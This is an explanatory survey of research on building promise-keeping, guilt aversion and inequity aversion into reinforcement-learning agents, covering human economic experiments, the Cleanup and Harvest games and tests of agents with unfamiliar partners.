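# Training commitment-keeping and social preferences into reinforcement-learning agents

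## Why a promise binds people and need not bind a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. When several agents share an environment, they often do badly together because each learns to raise only its own score. Researchers have tried to change this by giving agents some counterpart of the dispositions that help people cooperate: a dislike of unequal outcomes, something like guilt, a cost for going back on an announcement or, in language models, training in honesty. They want agents that keep agreements even when nobody can enforce them. It is still unclear how far such a disposition lasts when an agent meets partners it never trained with, and whether agents without it can exploit those that keep their word.

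### Social dilemmas

These dispositions matter most in social dilemmas, situations in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off if all do. In the smallest example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players reason this way, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3.

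A shared fishery has the same structure with more players. A boat that fishes harder keeps all of its extra catch, while the harm (thinner stocks and poorer returns for everyone's effort) falls mostly on the others. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) describes a laboratory version. Eight people receive tokens each round and divide them between a safe activity with a fixed return and a common resource that pays less per token as the group puts more in. The group earns most when it invests a total of 36 tokens in the resource. At the equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own investment, each person invests 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the group earns 39 percent of the maximum.

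### What a message is worth to a learner

A reinforcement-learning agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action based on what the agent observes. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, where reward is a number the agent receives after each step. Suppose two such agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and one can first send the message "I will cooperate". Game theorists call this message cheap talk because it changes none of the payoffs and leaves the sender free to defect.

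Let *q* be the probability that the partner cooperates after receiving the promise. Keeping the promise earns 3*q* on average, and breaking it earns 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 4*q* + 1. The gain from breaking it is therefore 1 + *q*, which is always positive and increases with *q*. Because defecting after a promise earns more reward than cooperating, training updates push the policy towards defection. Once the promise no longer predicts what the agent will do, a partner that is also learning will stop responding to it.

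This argument holds for a single encounter. *Promises and expectations* (Ederer and Stremitzer, 2017) follows the economist Avinash Dixit in listing three reasons to honour an obligation: an outside party enforces it, a bad reputation would lose future business, or the promise has moral force. An agent that maximises its own payoff can learn to respond to a fine, or to a partner that will retaliate later, because both affect its reward. Moral force does not affect its reward unless a designer adds it, usually as an intrinsic reward, which is a term added to the reward from the task itself. In the game above, deducting more than 2 points for defecting after a promise would be enough, since 1 + *q* never exceeds 2.

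The designer still has to choose what the term responds to. People already seem to have something like it, and economists have spent two decades trying to work out what it is.

### What talk does among people

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, asked whether people who share a resource can make credible commitments without an outside authority. They tested agreements alone, mutual punishment alone, and the two combined. Ostrom reports results for agreements alone from a later book by the same three researchers. Groups whose members had 25 tokens each earned 21 percent of the optimal yield when they could not talk, 55 percent after one discussion, and 73 percent with a discussion before every round, although nobody enforced the agreements and each decision stayed anonymous. When members had 10 tokens each, which left less room to cheat, groups earned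 99 percent with repeated discussions and 34 percent without any. Some people still broke their agreements. In the 25-token games, the defection rate was 25 percent after one discussion and 13 percent with repeated discussions.

Talking evidently did more than reveal the best plan, because when another experimenter simply told subjects the plan, their behaviour changed for only one round. But the groups that talked played many rounds together and could use the discussions to scold cheaters, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the promises themselves.

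*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) uses a game that two strangers, A and B, play only once. If A stays out, both get 5 dollars. If A comes in, B chooses whether to roll a die. If B doesn't roll, B gets 14 dollars and A gets nothing. If B rolls, B gets 10 dollars and A gets 12 unless the die comes up 1. A selfish B will not roll, so a selfish A who foresees this will stay out.

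In one treatment, B could first write A a free-form note. The share of Bs who chose to roll rose from 44 percent without notes to 67 percent with them, and the share of pairs in which A came in and B chose to roll rose from 20 to 50 percent. Notes from A to B did not have a comparable effect, which suggests that the statement must come from the person who faces the temptation. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports statistically indistinguishable results from a double-blind repeat designed to remove any pressure on the Bs to look good to the experimenter.

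### Guilt, or one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg explained their result by guilt aversion: people dislike giving a partner less than they believe the partner expected. As a formula,

*U* = *x* − γ · max(0, *e* − *y*)

Here *x* is one's own payoff, *y* is the partner's payoff, and *e* is the payoff one believes the partner expected. The weight γ ≥ 0 measures sensitivity to guilt. Giving more than the partner expected earns no bonus.

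In the die game a roll is worth 10 dollars to A on average (12 × 5/6). If B believes that A puts probability τ on a roll, then *e* is 10τ. Not rolling is worth 14 − 10γτ to B and rolling is worth 10, so B rolls when γτ is greater than 0.4. In this account a promise works only by raising τ. After promising, B supposes that A is counting on the roll, so not rolling is worth less to B. A promise that nobody believed would not raise τ, so it would not bind B.

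The beliefs the experimenters collected fit the theory. In the treatment with notes, Bs who rolled guessed that the As expected 73 percent of Bs to roll, while Bs who did not roll guessed 45 percent. But this correlation doesn't show that the beliefs caused the choices, because someone who already means to roll may assume that others expect it.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, raised this objection and tested the rival explanation that people dislike breaking their word as such. The experiment paired 192 students and let each pair exchange short messages. One member of each pair, picked at random, then faced the same choice about the die, with payoffs now in euros. Half of these deciders got a new partner before choosing. They knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier conversation, which usually contained a promise from someone else. The new partner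 did not know about the switch, and so had the same reason to expect a roll as anyone else who had received a promise.

Guilt over a partner's expectations does not fully explain why deciders kept their promises. Among deciders who had promised to roll, 73 percent rolled for the person they had promised, but only 54 percent rolled for a new partner whom someone else had promised. Guilt alone would have produced similar rates, because deciders' estimates of what the partner expected hardly differed (0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1). The 54 percent is also close to the 52 percent who rolled among deciders who had promised nothing and kept their original partner.

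Ederer and Stremitzer did the reverse, holding the promise fixed and varying the expectations. Their 280 subjects played a similar game, in which the promisor could give the recipient up to 12 dollars at a cost of up to 4 dollars. After the message, and after the recipient had agreed to play, both learned whether a random device was reliable or unreliable. The promisor had a 5 in 6 chance of being able to give anything with the reliable device and a 1 in 6 chance with the unreliable one, so a recipient facing the unreliable device had little reason to expect much. Only the promisor then learned whether giving was possible. Each promisor chose an amount for each device, so the study could compare the same person's choices after the same promise.

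Promisors who were able to give handed over an average of $7.08 under the reliable device and $6.48 under the unreliable one. The difference was small but statistically significant. Among people who had made no promise, it was smaller and not significant. Ederer and Stremitzer therefore proposed conditional guilt aversion, in which the weight γ applies only if one has made a promise to the other person. Their proposal can also explain the partner-switching result without assuming that people value keeping their word for its own sake, because a decider with a new partner had promised that partner nothing.

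I̶t̶ is worth looking at the sizes, though.

The change of device lowered promisors' estimate of the recipient's expectation from 7.18 dollars to 1.28, but the gift fell by only sixty cents. Someone moved only by guilt has no reason to give more than the other person expects, so most of the 6.48 dollars must have come from some other motive. Ederer and Stremitzer add an altruism term to their model, since many people gave without having promised. A preference for keeping one's word would also fit the results, and an experiment that varies only expectations cannot separate the two. People also differed a good deal, and just under half of the 104 subjects whose guilt the model could estimate showed none.

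Isolating people's preference for keeping their word requires a promise that the other side does not believe. In *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019) asked nearly 800 online workers to imagine telling a seller that they would buy a product for 100 dollars, and then finding it elsewhere for 85. In some versions they had promised to buy, and in others they had said that they planned to but could not promise. Each version also stated how confident the seller was that they would buy. The table gives the average stated likelihood of buying from the original seller, from 0 to 1, among respondents who had understood the scenario.

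| | Seller sure they will not buy | Seller thinks it 50:50 | Seller sure they will buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Promise | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

A promise raised the likelihood even when the seller expected nothing, which guilt aversion cannot explain. Expectations mattered even without a promise, which contradicts the strict version of conditional guilt. And expectations mattered somewhat more once there was a promise. In simplified form, the model behind the study is

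*U* = *x* − α*s* − *p*(β*b* + γ*s*)

where *s* is the shortfall from what the partner expected, *b* is 1 if one does not do what one said and 0 otherwise, and *p* is 1 if one promised and 0 if not. The weight α stands for guilt that needs no promise, γ for the extra guilt that a promise brings, and β for the dislike of breaking one's word.

No money depended on the answers, so respondents could say they keep promises without giving anything up, and the levels in the table probably overstate how reliably they do. The differences between the cells are stronger evidence because each respondent saw only one version, though the word "promise" may have suggested the respectable answer.

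Some researchers doubt that promises cause the good behaviour that follows them. *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* reports a trust game in which preventing people from making promises did not lower average cooperation, and concludes that cooperators are more likely to send promises. That tendency cannot explain the partner-switching result, because chance decided who kept their partner. Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, found that people behaved much the same with a bare, pre-written promise as with no messages. The words of a promise seem to have little effect by themselves, and much seems to depend on who said them, to whom, and whether they chose to.

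### Three things a designer might train

An agent has a social preference when its reward depends on what others receive as well as on its own payoff. One example is inequity aversion, a penalty for unequal rewards. A fishing agent trained this way might leave fish for its neighbours without having announced anything. However, such a preference does not make promises binding. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) pointed out that a promise does not change the possible distributions of money, so it should not alter the choice of someone who cares only about how the money is distributed.

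Commitment-keeping means doing what one announced or agreed to do, even when breaking the agreement would be advantageous. It corresponds to the weight β, and a consistency penalty targets it directly by deducting reward when an agent's action differs from its announcement. It requires no goodwill, since an agent that announces it will empty the bay and then does so has fully kept its word. Guilt aversion falls somewhere between commitment-keeping and concern for outcomes, because it depends on how the partner's payoff compares with what the partner expected. An agent with only the guilt term would have no reason to keep a promise its partner never believed.

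An honest speaker does not state what they believe to be false when they speak. A skipper can honestly report yesterday's catch without committing to anything about today's. If the skipper sincerely promises to take ten crates, but sees a full net the next morning and takes twenty, they have broken a promise without having lied. A language model could likewise describe its plans truthfully every time it is asked and still drop an agreement as soon as the payoffs favoured doing so.

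## Agents that dislike unequal rewards: the Cleanup and Harvest experiments

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published a formula for inequity aversion that fits much of what people do in laboratory games, such as refusing unfair offers and paying to punish free-riders. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned the formula into an intrinsic reward for agents with neural-network policies. Much later work on social preferences in learning agents uses their version of the formula, their two games, or both. The agents in these games cannot announce anything, so the experiments test concern for outcomes but not promise-keeping.

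For a group of *N* players, the Fehr–Schmidt utility of player *i* is

*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) · Σⱼ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) · Σⱼ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

where *r*ᵢ is the player's own payoff and each sum runs over the other players. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind others, and β sets the penalty for being ahead of them. (Both letters meant something else in the models of promising above.) Hughes and colleagues describe the penalties as simple models of envy and guilt. Guilt in this sense depends only on who has more, whereas guilt aversion depends on what the partner expected.

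### From single payoffs to running scores

The formula assumes that everyone gets paid at the same moment. In a game that unfolds over time, one agent may eat an apple at step 10 and another at step 12, and a step-by-step comparison would make each look rich and then poor. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave every agent a trace, a running score that fades:

*e*ⱼ(*t*) = *d* · *e*ⱼ(*t* − 1) + *r*ⱼ(*t*)

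Here *d* is a decay factor a little below 1. At each step an agent receives its reward from the game minus the two penalties, which now compare traces instead of payoffs. (The printed equation has a slip in its last term, which should compare the agent's own trace with each other agent's, as it does in the version given by Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*.)

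The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one agent in a group of five has a trace of 10 and the other four have traces of 4. The leading agent is 6 ahead of each of the others, or 24 in total, so it loses 0.05/4 × 24 = 0.3 points per step, where an apple is worth 1 point. If one agent has a trace of 4 and the others have traces of 10, the agent that is behind loses 5/4 × 24 = 30 points per step.

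The penalty for being ahead is much smaller than the penalty for being behind, but it recurs at every step until the trace fades. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used a decay factor of 0.975 in the same two games. With that value, if an agent is ahead of everyone and stays ahead, eating one more apple incurs a penalty of 0.05 points at once and about 2 points in total, before any discounting of later rewards, which is twice the reward for the apple.

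### Two games about apples

Cleanup and Harvest each place five agents on a grid for 1,000 steps. Each agent sees a 15-by-15 window around itself and every agent's reward trace, which is a decaying sum of that agent's past rewards. An agent scores one point for each apple it eats.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field fed by a river that steadily fills with waste. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow, and above a certain level none grow at all. Every episode starts just past that level, so there are no apples to eat until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward and takes an agent away from the field, where the others can eat the apples that grow as a result.

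Harvest resembles the shared fishery. Apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby. An empty spot refills after about 20 steps on average if three or more apples are close to it, and after about 200 if only one is. An agent gains by eating quickly, but if all the agents do so, they strip the orchard and it stays bare for the rest of the episode.

In both games an agent can also fire a beam that deducts 50 points from another agent and 1 from the shooter. To check that the games are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate and others to free-ride, for instance by removing an agent's ability to clean, and compared the two groups' scores.

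### What the penalties did

Ordinary agents failed at both games. Wang and colleagues report that theirs ended with a total of about 0 points in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, roughly what a group gets by eating everything as fast as it can.

In Cleanup, when all five agents had the penalty for being ahead, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group's total reward was high, with no need for fines. The penalty worked only if a large proportion of the group had it. In Harvest, the same penalty brought a small improvement when all five agents had it.

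The penalty for earning less than others did not help in Cleanup, but it helped a good deal in Harvest, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined the others when they ate too many apples, and they learned to hold back. The orchard lasted longer, but the fines cancelled a large part of the gain because each one removed 51 points from the group's total, as much as 51 apples add.

Three small two-player games in the paper's appendix show more clearly how the two penalties affect behavior. In one, agents with the penalty for being ahead often sent all their uneaten apples to a partner who had none, although this could only lower their own score. In another, agents with the penalty for being behind destroyed a richer partner's apples, although they gained nothing by it. Adding this second penalty therefore trains an agent to harm others who have more, and whether this helps the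 group depends on whether those others got more by overeating.

### Why each penalty suits one game

In both games, a selfish act earns reward immediately, while the harm it causes comes many steps later and is spread across the group. Reinforcement learning is poor at connecting actions with such distant consequences. The inequity penalties come much sooner, because an agent that overeats or lets others clean immediately earns more than they do. Hughes and colleagues tested this explanation by delaying the penalties. The benefit disappeared in both games, which suggests that the timing matters at least as much as the dislike of inequality.

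An agent that is ahead in Cleanup can reduce its penalty by cleaning the river, since that makes more apples for the others to eat, and it soon learns this by trial and error. An agent that is behind can only fine the agents eating apples, which doesn't clean the river.

Harvest requires agents to leave apples alone. Whether an agent is ahead depends on which apples are near it, and this changes so fast that the penalty for being ahead is a noisy signal. Fines are more precise because the target loses 50 points soon after overeating. Fining can also reduce an agent's penalty for being behind. Consider the agent whose trace is 4 while its four companions' traces are 10. If it fines one of them, it loses one point, so its own trace falls to 3 and the target's falls to −40. Only three agents are then ahead of it, each by 7, and its penalty drops from 30 to 26.25 points per step.

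A simplified model in the appendix helps explain why the penalty for being ahead works only when enough of the group cooperates. Suppose a cooperator gets a short-run reward of *c* and a defector gets a larger reward, *d*, and let *f* be the share of the group that cooperates. The group's average reward is then *d* − *f*(*d* − *c*), so a defector is ahead of it by *f*(*d* − *c*). If the penalty has weight *w*, the defector is left with *d* − *wf*(*d* − *c*), which is less than *c* only when *wf* is greater than 1. At a weight of 2, a cooperator does better than a defector once more than half the group cooperates. When almost everyone defects, a defector is barely ahead of the average, so the penalty is close to zero.

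### Can selfish agents take advantage?

Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", noting that cooperation required a group made up of such agents. This evidence is indirect. A mixed group might fail because selfish agents benefit from the cleaning without doing any, but it might also fail because agents that clean for selfish companions soon fall behind and no longer incur the penalty for being ahead, which was their reason to clean.

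In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, the penalty for being ahead can lower an agent's reward only when its partner cooperates. Defecting against a cooperator earns the agent 5 points and its partner 0, which is worth 5 − 5β to the agent. Mutual cooperation is worth 3, so the agent prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if β is above 0.4. Against a defector it is never ahead, so it defects to get 1 point instead of 0. With β at 0.6 and no penalty for being behind, it cooperates only if it thinks its partner is at least 50 percent likely to cooperate.

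An agent like this is hard to exploit for long if it can tell what its partner will do, but it also gives up easily. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, finds that beliefs also matter among players who value their partner's payoff. If these players lose more from being exploited than they would gain from exploiting a cooperator, the same payoffs can lead them to general cooperation or general defection, depending on what they believe about one another.

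### Paying an agent for its partner's success

A simpler social preference adds part of the partner's reward to the agent's own and ignores who is ahead. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, used

*U* = (1 − *k*) · own reward + *k* · partner's reward

with *k* at 0 for a selfish agent and 0.5 for a prosocial one. They studied Stag Hunts, in which two players do best by hunting together but a player who hunts alone does badly. Foraging is safe and pays less than a joint hunt. Unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, nobody gains by letting down a partner who hunts. The danger is that both players forage because neither trusts the other to turn up.

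Suppose each player earns 2 points from hunting together, earns 1 from foraging whatever the partner does, and loses 2 from hunting alone. A selfish player should hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 75 percent likely to hunt. For a prosocial player the threshold is 37.5 percent, because it also counts the loss its partner would take by hunting alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising *k* for either player enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting. In their simulations of this simple game, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. A designer who controls only one agent and cares only about its score may therefore want it to be prosocial.

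The effect weakened as the games grew. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network in which each played the Stag Hunt with its neighbours. Making the central agent prosocial on a star-shaped network greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted. A single prosocial agent had little influence on a fully connected network. In another game, each of five players chooses an effort level, and the lowest choice determines what everybody earns. Coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. In a grid version of the Stag Hunt, where the stag chases the nearest agent, one prosocial agent made little difference because two agents exploring at random seldom step on the stag together.

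Social dilemmas are riskier for such an agent, and Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that its partner may exploit it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent with *k* = 0.5 values being exploited at 2.5, half of the defector's 5 points, and mutual defection at only 1. It will therefore keep cooperating with a partner that always defects, and earn nothing. Inequity aversion gives at least some protection, since an inequity-averse agent gets no satisfaction from a defector's gains.

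### Letting evolution choose the reward

Wang and colleagues asked whether such preferences would emerge without being designed. Each game had five players, drawn from a population of 50. Each agent had a small neural network that converted the traces of all five players into an intrinsic reward. The agents learned by ordinary reinforcement learning during their lifetimes, while an evolutionary process copied and mutated the more successful reward networks.

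When each agent had its own reward network, copied according to that agent's own score, and the experimenters drew groups at random, the networks rewarded selfish behavior. They didn't improve results in Cleanup and improved them moderately in Harvest. Evolutionary theory predicts this, because an agent with a generous reward function shares the benefits with agents that lack one, raising their scores and lowering its own.

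Wang and colleagues produced cooperation in two ways. The first was to group cooperative agents together, which worked well but required a reliable public signal of how cooperative each agent was. The second was to give all five players in an episode the same reward network and copy networks according to the group's total score. With a shared network, randomly drawn groups did as well as the hand-built inequity-averse agents. Both methods ensure that a generous agent plays with others like it, so neither shows how such an agent would fare among selfish ones.

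The evolved networks also differed between the games. In Cleanup it was enough to treat other agents' rewards as rewarding, while Harvest needed a more complicated function with two large weights of opposite sign. Hughes and colleagues had likewise found that the effects of their two penalties differed between the games. A preference that helps in one dilemma may well do nothing in another, and a designer often won't know in advance which kind of dilemma an agent will face.

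*Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Collins, 2025) tests a penalty for agents that fail to help another agent when they could have done so at little loss to themselves. In a foraging game, agents with the penalty needed less experience than ordinary agents to learn to share resources. But the rules that define a failure to help apply only to that game, and Collins is looking for a more general measure to replace them.

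### Mixed populations

People differ in how much they care about others, and McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether populations of agents should differ too. They gave each agent a Social Value Orientation, a target for how reward should divide between itself and the rest of its group. An angle expresses the division:

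θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 0° when the agent collects all the reward, 45° when the reward is divided equally, and 90° when the other agents collect it all. The intrinsic reward is a penalty proportional to the difference between this angle and the agent's target angle.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup and a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. All agents in a uniform population had the same target, while targets in a mixed population varied around an average. The table shows the mean total reward per group, with equality in brackets, where 1 means every agent received the same reward.

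| Population | Target angle | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed | 45° on average | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed | 75° on average | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Populations of pure altruists earned a lot in total, but they split into many workers and a few recipients who collected most of the reward. Some agents had to collect the rewards even though all of them preferred that others did. The mixed populations with an average of 75° shared their rewards much more evenly and did far better in Cleanup.

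McKee and colleagues credit the variety of preferences, but their design makes this hard to establish. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed populations differ from the uniform ones in both average and variety. The two kinds share only one average, 45°, and their results there were close. In Harvest they were 764 and 666, with a large spread between runs, and in Cleanup both were almost zero. A moderate amount of selfishness may have helped more than diversity did.

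### Later tests of the inequity penalties

Mohamed and colleagues trained inequity-averse agents again in 2026, using a newer learning algorithm and maps on which every agent could see everything, and got much less favourable results. In Cleanup with five agents, a strong penalty for being ahead led the agents to stop eating. The arithmetic given earlier suggests why. Once the penalty for eating an extra apple exceeds the reward, an agent that is ahead should stop eating, but cleaning is only one of the things it can do instead. Mohamed and colleagues had to use a weak penalty, and performance declined as the group grew.

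In Harvest, now with seven agents, the group did worse, averaging a total of −1,935 points, because the agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Each hit takes 51 points from the group, so about 38 hits in an episode would produce that total if nobody ate anything. Hughes and colleagues also saw heavy fines, but in their experiment the apples saved were worth more than the fines. The two set-ups differ in group size, map and algorithm, so it isn't clear which difference changed the result. The benefit in Harvest evidently depends on agents rarely fining one another.

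According to Mohamed and colleagues, the traces are part of the problem because they make an agent that has just eaten look much better off than one that has just cleaned, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. In their alternative, each agent learns to predict its own rewards, uses those predictions to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees them do, and adds an estimate of what their positions will earn later. With this version of inequity aversion, each of the five agents in Cleanup took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

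The group earned about 12 percent less in total than agents that received a share of the others' average reward. But in the reward-sharing group, the two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. With the look-ahead, cooperation collapsed when each agent could see only a 15-by-15 window. An agent that misjudges how much reward the others are likely to earn will respond to inequality that doesn't exist.

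Inequity aversion also assumes that agents doing equally well by their own standards should receive equal rewards. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) dropped this assumption. In its version of Harvest, five agents earned 0.5 points per apple and five earned 1.5, and the beam removed its target from play for 25 steps instead of fining it. Inequity aversion penalised the low earners so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. Agents with a Social Value Orientation earned more, but the low earners among them aimed their beams at the high earners, whether or not the targets had overharvested, because removing one narrowed the reward gap.

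Demir and colleagues fix this by rescaling each agent's trace to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values that agent has reached so far. They also let the designer set a heavier penalty for more influential agents. With these changes, both types of agent harvested and the targeted attacks ended. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) bases fairness on the logarithms of payoffs, so that doubling a payoff counts the same for a poor agent as for a rich one.

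### Partners from outside the training group

In both of these 2026 studies, agents were tested with the same agents they had trained alongside, so the results don't show how an inequity-averse agent behaves among strangers. The penalties shape the policy during training, but the finished policy only maps observations to actions. If those observations included every agent's reward trace, as they did for Hughes and colleagues, the agent may fail with partners whose rewards it cannot observe. The division of labour may also break down, because if the same two agents always clean, a new group that includes neither may have no cleaner.

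In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a test of how well agents cope with others they have never met. Developers can train their agents for as long as they like in a game such as Cleanup or Harvest. The test then mixes copies of those agents with unfamiliar ones, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as a minority that must fit in. The agents under test don't learn any further, and only they are scored. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward often coped less well with strangers than agents trained on their own reward alone. This shows that high scores within a training group can be a poor guide to performance with strangers. It doesn't settle how inequity-averse agents would do, because full reward sharing is the extreme case of a social preference.

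A contest based on Melting Pot drew 23 teams, whose entries faced 51 scenarios held back from training. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, compared the entries' scores with the cooperative abilities that each scenario demanded. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no such abilities, and some lower-ranked entries appeared to be better cooperators. The winning team used hand-written rules tailored to particular games. Agents with no cooperative disposition can therefore achieve a good average score among strangers, so a test of inequity aversion would need separate results for the scenarios in which cooperating lowers an agent's own reward and the strangers are selfish.

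## Guilt as a penalty: learning agents and simulated populations

The inequity penalties in Cleanup and Harvest depend on who has more. Guilt needs a different trigger, and researchers who have built it into artificial agents disagree on which. In one design, an agent loses reward when its partner gets less than the agent thinks the partner expected. In another, it loses reward when it gambles on its partner's behalf and the partner does badly. A third design, from evolutionary game theory, reduces agents' payoffs after they defect. The choice of trigger largely determines whether a partner without guilt can exploit an agent that has it.

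### Estimating what a partner expects

The guilt formula from the human experiments depends on the payoff an agent's partner expected, which the agent cannot observe. In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020), learning agents estimated this expected payoff while playing the Stag Hunt in pairs. In the simplest version, two players get 40 points each if they both hunt stag and 20 each if they both trap hares. If they choose differently, the one trapping hares gets 30 and the one hunting stag gets nothing.

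Each agent keeps two running estimates. The first, *p*, is the probability that its partner will hunt stag. The second, *q*, is the agent's guess at the probability its partner assigns to the agent hunting stag. Psychologists call this sort of reasoning about other minds theory of mind. After each round, each player learns what the other did, and the agent updates its estimates as follows.

1. It uses *q* to work out which choice would pay a selfish partner more, and takes that choice as its prediction.
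2. It compares the prediction with what the partner did. A confidence score *k*, between 0 and 1, moves towards 1 if the prediction was right and towards 0 if it was wrong.
3. It moves *p* towards the predicted choice by a fraction *k* of the distance.
4. It moves *q* towards its own latest choice by the same fraction, on the assumption that the partner has noticed what it did.
5. From *p* and *q* it calculates *e*, the average payoff the partner should have been expecting.
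6. It subtracts γ · max(0, *e* − *y*) from its own reward, where *y* is what the partner received, and learns from the result.

Suppose *p* and *q* are both 0.5. The four combinations of choices are then equally likely, and *e* is the average of 40, 30, 20 and 0, or 22.5. If both players trap hares, the partner gets 20, which is 2.5 less than it expected, and guilt reduces the agent's 20 points to 20 − 2.5γ. If the agent hunts stag alone, it earns nothing, but its partner gets 30, so there is no guilt. The agent therefore prefers to hunt stag when γ is above 8, even if its partner traps hares.

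Nguyen and colleagues proved the general version. In this game, if *e* is above 20 and γ is greater than 20/(min(*e*, 30) − 20), trapping hares together is no longer an equilibrium and only the joint stag hunt remains. Their first experiment set γ to 200, so any expectation above 20.1 is enough. But if the partner expects 20 or less, as when *p* and *q* are both 0.2 and *e* is 19.2, guilt has no effect at any γ, because two hare trappers do not disappoint each other.

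### The Stag Hunt results

Nguyen and colleagues had pairs of these agents play 500 rounds from many different starting probabilities and compared them with guilt-averse agents that never revised *q*. The agents that revised it were more likely to end up hunting stag, and the gap was widest when both players started out unlikely to do so. Based on the formula, this may be because an agent that hunts stag a few times raises its *q*. If *q* goes from 0.2 to 0.5 while *p* stays at 0.2, *e* rises from 19.2 to 24, so trapping hares now disappoints the partner. An agent with a fixed *q* doesn't account for this change.

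A second experiment matched agents at random within a group for 5,000 rounds. Groups of only guilt-averse agents earned more than groups of Pavlov agents, which become more likely to hunt stag after both players make the same choice and less likely after they make different ones. In small groups, replacing one Pavlov agent with a guilt-averse one also raised earnings.

The remaining tests used neural-network agents. On a 4-by-4 grid, two agents earned 4 points each if they caught the stag together and 2 each if they both caught hares. If only one caught a hare, it earned 3 and the other earned nothing. Ordinary learners failed to learn the joint hunt whether they started near the stag or near the hares. Agents with the inequity penalties of Hughes and colleagues learned it from both positions. They learned as fast as the guilt-averse agents when they started near the stag, but more slowly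 when they started near the hares. The agents that revised *q* were the fastest from there. In a larger game, agents could collect treasure worth 10 points alone or fight a beast worth 300. Adding guilt to an existing exploration method led them to attack the beast together sooner.

These results are about coordination, since an agent in the Stag Hunt gains nothing by defecting on a partner who cooperates. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test the agents against exploitative partners, and the formula suggests that such partners could be a problem. Suppose that in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma a guilt-averse agent has been cooperating with a partner that always defects, so the partner gets 5 points each time. The agent's *p* falls towards 0 and its *q* rises towards 1, so *e* approaches 5 as the agent learns that its partner expects to exploit it. Defecting would now earn the agent 1 point instead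 of 0, but would leave the partner 4 points short of its expectation. If γ is above 0.25, the agent keeps cooperating and earning 0 points.

This problem affects agents that begin by being generous. An agent that had defected from the start would avoid it, since its partner would expect only 1 point and get it. Ederer and Stremitzer propose that people feel this guilt only towards someone to whom they have made a promise, which would prevent the problem where no promise exists. The agents here cannot make promises, and their guilt applies to any expectation, including an exploiter's.

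The method also relies on information that an agent may not have in other settings. Each agent knows its partner's payoffs, and at the end of every round it learns whether the partner's behaviour counted as cooperative. The neural-network versions use the estimates to calculate the reward during training, so a trained policy would have no obvious way to respond to what a new partner expects.

### Setting the size of the penalty from human data

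A γ of 200 is not an estimate of human guilt. Designers normally pick such weights by hand, or try several and keep the one that works. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure one instead.

Mehta and Shah used data from an earlier experiment in which 40 people in a brain scanner chose between a safe payoff and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. In some trials the participant's choice affected only themselves, in others it also affected a partner, and in others the partner chose for both. Every two to four trials, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Mehta and Shah estimated how much each kind of outcome changed these ratings. They defined guilt as the extra drop in happiness when a partner's bad result followed from the participant's choice rather than the partner's, and estimated it at 1.118 points. The calculation uses only the outcomes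 and the ratings, not the brain images, although the paper's subtitle calls the method neurally grounded.
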